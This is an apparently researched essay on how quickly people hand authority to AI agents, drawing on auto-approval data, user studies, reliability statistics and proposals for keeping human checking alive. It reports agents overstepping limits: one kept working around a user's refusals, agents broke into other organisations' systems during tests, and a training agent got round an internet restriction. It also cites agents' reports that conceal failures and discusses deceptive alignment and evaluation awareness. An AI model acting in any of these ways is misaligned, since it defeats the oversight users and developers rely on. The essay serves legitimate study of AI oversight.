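Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

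Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. Users who had set a different default could keep it, and Claude Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps as well.

As a result, a new user who never opens the settings now gives Claude Code more authority than most new users did in February, without having seen it succeed at anything. Future rates of automatic approval will also be much harder to interpret as a sign of trust.

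Many users were already reducing the number of permission prompts on their own. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let at least some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

### What people will let an agent do

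Usage records show what people approved but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide what to approve. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

About 70% of those 107 said they paid close attention to permissions, while 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably several times. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

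This fits the earlier research on how a good record weakens monitoring, but some people monitored less for other reasons. One interviewee said that if they had three hours to deliver something, they would only test whether the agent's code worked, without reading any of it. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns what to approve from a user's past approvals. If someone clicked "approve" because they were in a hurry, the software would wrongly treat this as a lasting preference.

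People also said some permissions were off limits. While 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 56.1% would never give an agent administrator rights and 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data. Within these limits, 57% were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or the company behind it.

Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not apply to software practitioners in general. People may also overestimate how careful they are. In this study, 70% reported paying close attention, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, although the two studies involved different people and tasks.

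Refusing an agent's request may also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought the agent had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had tried to set.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen studied how the same person's trust varies between tasks. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

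| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email task, and they wanted to approve its actions there far more than in any other task. All 20 were concerned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. One had told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

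Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", when people think the agent did the work well but are unhappy that it acted without their authorization. They suggest that the students reacted so strongly because the email reached another person and couldn't be unsent. High stakes alone don't seem to produce this reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment could have had worse consequences, yet few students wanted the agent to ask before checking it. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could look at before doing anything.

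The email task was also rated the least successful, so the quality of the email may explain some of the lost trust. It is less likely to explain the demand for approval, which was much higher than in any other task. The students used a test account with made-up documents in a session of about 45 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still want to approve each email after the agent had sent a hundred good ones.

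### Beliefs carried from one task to another

The same AI system can edit a letter, plan a trip and write a program, so people often have to decide whether to trust it with a task they have never seen it do. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether an AI's success at one task makes people expect it to succeed at another.

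The 240 American participants did three tasks, in varying order, with a simulated AI assistant. It was right 30% of the time when detecting grammar errors, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

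People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone's last estimate was on one task, their first estimate on the next was typically 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing that the AI was right 80% of the time would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate about 10 to 15 points higher than someone whose last estimate was 45%.

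Biswas and colleagues describe a rational user as one who starts afresh with each task. This seems too strict, because the strengths that help a system do one task well may also help it with another. Carrying over some trust is reasonable when people don't know how closely the tasks are related. It becomes dangerous when a good record on easy or reversible work leads people to hand over work where errors are harder to spot or undo.

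Within each task, people also changed their estimates too slowly. After each result, they moved their estimates on average about half as far as an ideal Bayesian learner would have. People in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment had seemed to overreact to failures, but they were rating their trust rather than estimating the chance of a correct answer.

The more accurate people believed the AI was, the more likely they were to let it answer. The evidence on self-confidence is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, self-confidence reduced reliance on the AI even when beliefs about the AI stayed the same, but according to the introduction, it didn't.

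Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people carry over a general view of how competent a system is but decide separately what it may do. This would explain how beliefs can carry over, as Biswas and colleagues found, even though the students reacted differently to email and file searches. A user might be confident that an agent can write a good email and still refuse to let it send one.

### Authority inside organisations

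In an organisation, one person can give an agent authority on behalf of many others, even if each of them has not built up trust in it. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through a central setting, according to Anthropic's August post. Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

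Anthropic also uses its own agents heavily. The February study reported that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the company's hardest internal tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have intervened less because they trusted it more, but a better agent also needs less help, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they monitored it less.

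In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The increase is better evidence of increasing automation than of increasing authority, because an agent can direct research while people still decide what it may run or change.

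Supervision becomes harder to maintain as the amount of work grows. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. An organisation in this position has a reason to review less even if its trust in the agent hasn't changed, because each hour of careful checking now delays more work.

### Permissions withdrawn and restored in 2026

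In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, and both suspended some of their agents' work. Pausing training or testing takes away authority, because agents in training can also run programs and use tools.

According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Reuters had reported earlier in August that OpenAI was pausing internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work didn't meet strengthened controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a halt to external cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

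On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI's largest run could go ahead, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its next model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

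A suspended agent can't regain trust through new successes, so OpenAI based its condition for resuming on safeguards, which are evidence of process in Lee and See's terms. But the September incident shows how uncertain such evidence can be until the safeguards have been tested in use.

A company can also give AI agents more authority in one area while reducing it in another. Anthropic reported the pause in its own training in the same month that it stopped asking many customers to approve Claude Code's actions.

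### Do users still oversee their agents?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and results. Most requests for approval are routine, so the user gets tired and starts approving them without much thought. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have maintained the user's skills. When the agent makes a serious mistake, the user may have neither the attention to notice it nor the knowledge to fix it.

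Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired users could affect the agents. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train their models on them, these users will reward plans that are easy to skim and explanations that sound confident. The models could then learn to produce more of these, making careful oversight even harder.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and people's accounts of their own work. It presents the feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it is happening. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

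Anthropic's February study argues, more optimistically, that experienced users still oversee agents but do it differently. Instead of approving every action, they watch the agent's work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is a sign of active monitoring, and oversight depends on whether users can intervene when they need to.

The interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem, because many had little to do with catching a dangerous action. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in another 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that even experienced users intervene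 in fewer than 10% of turns, though someone can watch closely and find no reason to step in.

A higher interruption rate per turn may not mean closer monitoring either, if experienced users' turns contain more actions. Anthropic's June analysis found that a typical prompt led to about five actions for novices at the task and 12 for experts. If experienced Claude Code users' turns were longer than new users' by the same proportion, interruptions would fall from one per 100 actions to one per 133 with experience. This is only an illustration, because expertise in a task isn't the same as long experience with the product.

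Anthropic and its critics agree that asking people to approve every action works badly. Anthropic wants an automated check to handle most decisions. Mitchell and colleagues would also use automated checks, but they put more emphasis on preserving people's ability to judge for themselves. For example, they would have people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take regular breaks and practise the work without AI.

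They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its overseer catches them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was similar, but it tested how well people answer permission prompts. To test Anthropic's claim about experienced users, someone would have to plant errors in long, auto-approved sessions on those users' own projects and count how many errors the users notice before the agent finishes.

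## How fast authority would pass to a consistently excellent AI

Suppose a company adopts an AI system that can do most office work, and its users almost never see it make a mistake. Research on older automation suggests that they would come to trust it within tens of tasks. They would use it wherever they trusted it more than themselves, and they would check it less because they rarely found anything wrong. In laboratory studies, this reverses mainly when people notice a failure. An AI with almost no visible failures would therefore keep gaining authority until something other than evidence of error stopped it, such as a law or people's reluctance to let it act alone.

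No experiment has tested this whole argument, and some of its steps carry over from pumps and autopilots to a general AI better than others.

### From good performance to authority

People base their trust in a machine largely on what they see it do, and this should apply to an AI too. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people's estimates of a simulated assistant's accuracy followed its results, if rather slowly. Trust in a general AI may take longer to settle than trust in a pump, which does only one job, because each new kind of task partly restarts the process. Trust will also depend on how good the AI's work looks, which is a less reliable guide than a pump's gauges because a legal memo can read well and still be wrong.

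People will probably also compare their trust in an AI with their confidence in doing the task themselves, but many will start with less confidence than the operators of the simulated pasteurizer, who had learned to run it by hand. Someone who can't program, for example, can't take over when an AI writes software for them. In Gao and Lee's formula, an operator with a self-confidence of 0.1 out of 1 has a 93% chance of using automatic control even if their trust is only 0.5. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it suggests that people may rely heavily on an AI without trusting it very much.

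There is much less laboratory evidence on how people go from using automation to giving it authority. An operator who leaves a pump on automatic can take back control at any moment, and engineers have already decided what the controller may do. With AI agents, people seem to hand over the details first. Anthropic found that in Claude Code sessions, people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

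The decline in monitoring carries over best to AI, because it depends mostly on the limits of human attention. Researchers have seen it with engine monitors, partly automated cars and permission prompts. AI agents may make it worse by producing more than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

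The weakest step is the loss of trust after a failure, which is supposed to correct the other steps. A failure can lower trust only if somebody notices it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal their failures. Users may also blame a failure on an old version and expect the new one to be better. Even if they lose trust, they may no longer be able to do the work themselves.

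### Rough predictions for different decisions

Authority would probably grow at very different speeds depending on what the AI was doing and who had to give permission.

| Decision | Prediction | Rough timescale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes, reversible tasks | Most regular users stop approving each action | Weeks to months, or immediately if this is the default | Partly observed in coding, extrapolated to other work |
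| Irreversible acts | Users still want to approve them but examine requests less carefully | Tens of requests for checking to weaken, months or years for people to give up approval | Weaker checking observed in coding, the rest extrapolated |
| Company policy | Managers give agents authority on behalf of their staff | Months | Extrapolated from a few companies |
| Public regulation | Regulators extend permission in stages | Years to decades | Extrapolated from aircraft and robotaxis |

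The best evidence for the first prediction is that Claude Code users' rate of full auto-approval doubled by 750 sessions, which takes about five months at five sessions a day. They still used it in fewer than half of their sessions, so the prediction depends on the trend continuing and on companies changing the default, as Anthropic has since done.

Some evidence suggests that authority would pass more slowly. Anthropic's February study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), so people were less involved in the work that was probably harder to check. Claude made these classifications.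 Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can often test a change and undo it. Accountants or lawyers may be slower to hand over authority.

People's stated preferences suggest they would be slow to give an AI authority over irreversible acts. When Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students to recruit for their experiment, only 6% preferred to delegate completely to an automated system. The 20 who then used the experiment's agent strongly agreed that they would rather approve important actions (an average of 4.60 out of 5). They used it for less than an hour, though, and no study seems to have followed people for months to see whether they eventually let an agent send emails or make payments without approval.

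People can keep the right to approve an action without examining it. Anthropic's paid testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 or more prompts than early in a session. An AI could therefore have a good deal of authority in practice while a person still formally approved everything it did.

Institutions vary even more in speed. American regulators took more than two decades to extend the range of twin-engine airliners, and California took years to allow Waymo's citywide paid service, but a company can change a default for all its employees in a day.

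Regulators don't always wait for proof of safety either. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the usual safety target for a critical aircraft system was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The guidelines for certifying flight software set no such number, because no available method could show that software had met it. They called for good engineering practice and documentation instead. If regulators treat AI the same way, the lack of proof may not long delay the transfer of authority.

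### What a clean record proves

People's trust can settle long before a machine's record says much about how often it fails. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

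The approximation works for all but very short records because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 750 | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

After 20 perfect trials, the machine could still plausibly fail one time in seven. In laboratory studies, trust often settles within about that many trials. The students in Jieun Lee's study had reached their usual level of trust by the second run of the main experiment. They had trained on the plant beforehand, so they had more than two runs to go on, but people clearly don't wait for a record that would justify great confidence by itself.

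The same applies to coding agents. A user whose first 50 sessions all went well can rule out a failure rate above about 6% per session. After 750 good sessions the limit is 0.4%, which could still mean a bad session every 50 days for someone who runs five a day. Counting each action as a trial would make the record look much longer than it is, because one misunderstanding can affect every action in a session.

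For rare disasters, the required track record becomes impractically long. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

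That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were the same as human drivers', estimating it to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the fleet 400 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

Less serious accidents provide evidence much sooner because they happen more often. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher after about 3.9 million miles without an injury. A regulator could also use minor failures to assess an AI that handles payments or medical records, provided that minor failures have similar causes to serious ones.

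Littlewood and Strigini put the problem another way. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Based on its record alone, a program that has worked perfectly for a year therefore has an even chance of failing within the next year. Its chance of lasting another nine years is 10%. A program would need to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

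Observers usually know something else, such as how the developers built and tested the program. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this can justify more confidence, but only if there is good evidence for it. In one of their examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, has to be nearly that confident before testing, because the test adds very little.

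An AI service can build up a record much faster than a car can, because many copies can work at once. At a million tasks a day, it would complete 3,000 in about four minutes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Confidence then depended more on other things, such as whether the test could reliably recognise a wrong answer. Recognising wrong answers is likely to be the main difficulty with a general AI, since a million essays or contracts are a record of success only if someone can tell which ones were good.

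### Why a long record may not carry over

A performance record is evidence about the kind of work that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much less reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to predict the effect. An engineer can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry. Software often has no equivalent of load, because it fails under particular combinations of circumstances.

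People will tend to give harder and more important work to an AI as they trust it more, so its record will usually come from easier tasks than the ones it is about to do. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 actions perfectly and 0.8% of them were irreversible, the share that Anthropic found. Then only 24 of its successes were irreversible actions. If those actions are harder or otherwise different, the upper bound on their failure rate is 12%, compared with 0.1% for the whole record.

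New versions raise a similar problem. The evidence from an old model applies to its successor only as far as the two are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They consider a developer whose method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next product will also succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

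If an AI company's first eight models all met some high standard, the formula gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it. That estimate may be too high, because the formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. An update that fixes one fault can introduce a worse one, and detecting it from performance alone requires watching the new version for a long time.

Remaining faults also get harder to find as a program improves. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing had to increase almost twelvefold to raise the estimated average time between failures less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single user would almost certainly never see such an error, but a service running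 5,000 copies would have one from each such fault about once a year.

Finally, a record can look clean because people miss the errors. If reviewers catch a fraction *d* of errors and find none in *n* outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(*nd*). If they catch only 13.6% of errors, the same rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, 3,000 apparently perfect outputs are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.7%. That is seven times the upper bound they would calculate if they assumed they caught every error. If they can't recognise a certain kind of error, they can't learn from the record how often it happens.

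### A system that performs well to gain authority

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not people are deciding how much to trust it. That is true of a pump, but a sufficiently capable AI might behave differently if it had goals of its own and understood that good behaviour would get it more freedom to pursue them.

Nick Bostrom described this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worked out how training might produce such a system, which they call deceptively aligned. The system would need to have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understand what its training rewards, and expect the risk of being modified to end eventually.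 It could then best protect its goal by doing what the developers want until that risk ends.

An AI that behaves well for strategic reasons would leave the same record as a well-meaning one. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if the evidence is more likely under one than the other. If an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI is behaving well for strategic reasons, and both kinds of AI would complete every task perfectly, the chance is still 1% after 3,000 tasks or three million.

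The record would help show whether the system is strategic if a strategic system sometimes gave itself away. With a 0.1% chance of doing so on each task, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without giving itself away, and the observer's estimate of the probability that the system is strategic would fall from 1% to about 0.05%. But this works only if someone would notice the slip, and a more capable system should slip less often.

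Developers could test how an AI behaves when it seems to have a chance to misbehave unseen, but the test will fail if the AI recognises it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the best model gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Because the models were asked to look for tests, the study doesn't show that they notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do. Still, the result makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

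None of this shows that any current AI is strategic in this way, and researchers disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce one that is. The argument is only that a long run of good work, though strong evidence that a system can do the work, can't show what the system would do with authority it doesn't yet have.

### What would slow the process, and what would speed it up

People may hesitate to trust an AI with an excellent record because a different AI has failed. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In research by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI cause harm became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and this kind of generalisation was weaker when a person had done the harm. A well-publicised accident could therefore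 slow the adoption of unrelated systems. The effect may not last, and it isn't universal, since Waymo kept its permits after Cruise lost its own.

Rules can slow the transfer of authority to an AI, however much users trust it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, makes human oversight one of the main safeguards for high-risk systems and calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias. But it is harder for a law to require overseers to pay attention than to require them to be present.

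Liability has a similar weakness. A company that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to limit what the agent does alone, but it also has a reason to keep an employee who approves everything, so that there is someone to hold responsible. We can only guess which would be more common, because most studies of trust in automation have involved people who faced no legal consequences.

The time that checking takes, however, would push companies to hand over authority sooner. According to Anthropic, a typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, each of which leads to around 10 actions. If a person took 30 seconds to check each action, a session would need about 20 minutes of checking. A company that skipped the checks would save that time immediately, while the harm from a missed error might not appear for years, or ever. Its competitors would then be under pressure to do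 the same, even if their own staff trusted the AI no more than before.

Authority passed to an AI is harder to take back once employees have lost their skills. If they can no longer do the work, they can't easily resume it after a failure, and they are worse at judging whether the AI does it well.

Liability, rules and people's reluctance to let an AI take irreversible actions mainly limit what it is formally allowed to do, while cost, competition and people's loss of skill mainly reduce how much anyone checks its work. The pressures that reduce checking act every day, whereas accidents and new laws are occasional. It therefore seems likely that effective oversight would decline well before the AI was formally given more authority. For example, employees might still sign off an AI's payments and contracts after most of them had stopped reading what they signed.

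### Ways to keep people checking

Some evidence supports letting people see a system fail during training. In Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, students who had seen an early failure checked more and were less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. But the difference in errors was barely significant, and the experiment lasted only a few hours. People working with an AI that visibly fails once a year would probably need the training repeated.

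Planting errors in real work would repeat it continually. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in one output in 1,000 and its company adds a deliberate mistake to one in 50. Reviewers would meet errors about 21 times as often, which would give them a reason to keep looking. The company would also learn what share of the planted errors reviewers catch. If they catch 75% and find no real errors in 3,000 outputs, the company could infer that the AI's failure rate is below about 0.13%, assuming that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

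The AI's real errors may well be harder to catch than planted ones, because people plant errors they can think of, and reviewers may learn what those look like. The company also has to make sure that nobody acts on a planted error that slips through, which is easier with a draft report than with a live payment.

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, people were much better at catching an engine monitor's failures when its reliability varied. But the monitor had to miss almost half of the malfunctions for half of the time, and nobody would want to make a good AI that much worse. Planted errors could vary how reliable the AI seems without reducing the quality of the final work, though no one has tested whether this would keep people as alert.

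Another approach is to ask for approval less often. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users should be able to set permissions by type of action, so that an agent always asks before sending an email but never before searching a folder. If an agent asked only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of all its actions, a user would see about one request every three typical coding sessions. That might be few enough to read properly. But someone still has to decide which actions are irreversible, and Pochampally and colleagues warn that people faced with too many settings may allow everything.

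Giving people time to object may also help. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) in which the most automated aid carried out repairs unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. People with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. The groups were under different time pressure, so the veto may not have caused the extra checking.

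Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that organisations rotate overseers to protect their attention, and train them to recognise when they are tired. Both measures are based on the idea that attention runs out, which fits the research on monitoring, but the paper argues for such measures without testing them together.

These remedies all try to improve the person, whereas Littlewood and Strigini favour designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so they also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. An organisation could similarly cap the money an AI agent can spend, or have a different system check its work.

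Adding a second system improves reliability less than it would if the two systems failed independently. Two independent programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases would both fail on the same case once in a million. In experiments with programs written by separate teams, reliability improved, but by much less than this, partly because inputs that are difficult for one program tend to be difficult for the other. Two AI models trained on similar data may have the same problem.

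Planted errors and better reviewers would do little to expose an AI that behaved well only to gain authority, because it might make no errors until it had that authority. A spending cap would still limit the damage. To tell whether an AI was doing this, developers would need evidence about how training shaped it and how it works internally. In Lee and See's terms, this is evidence of purpose and process.
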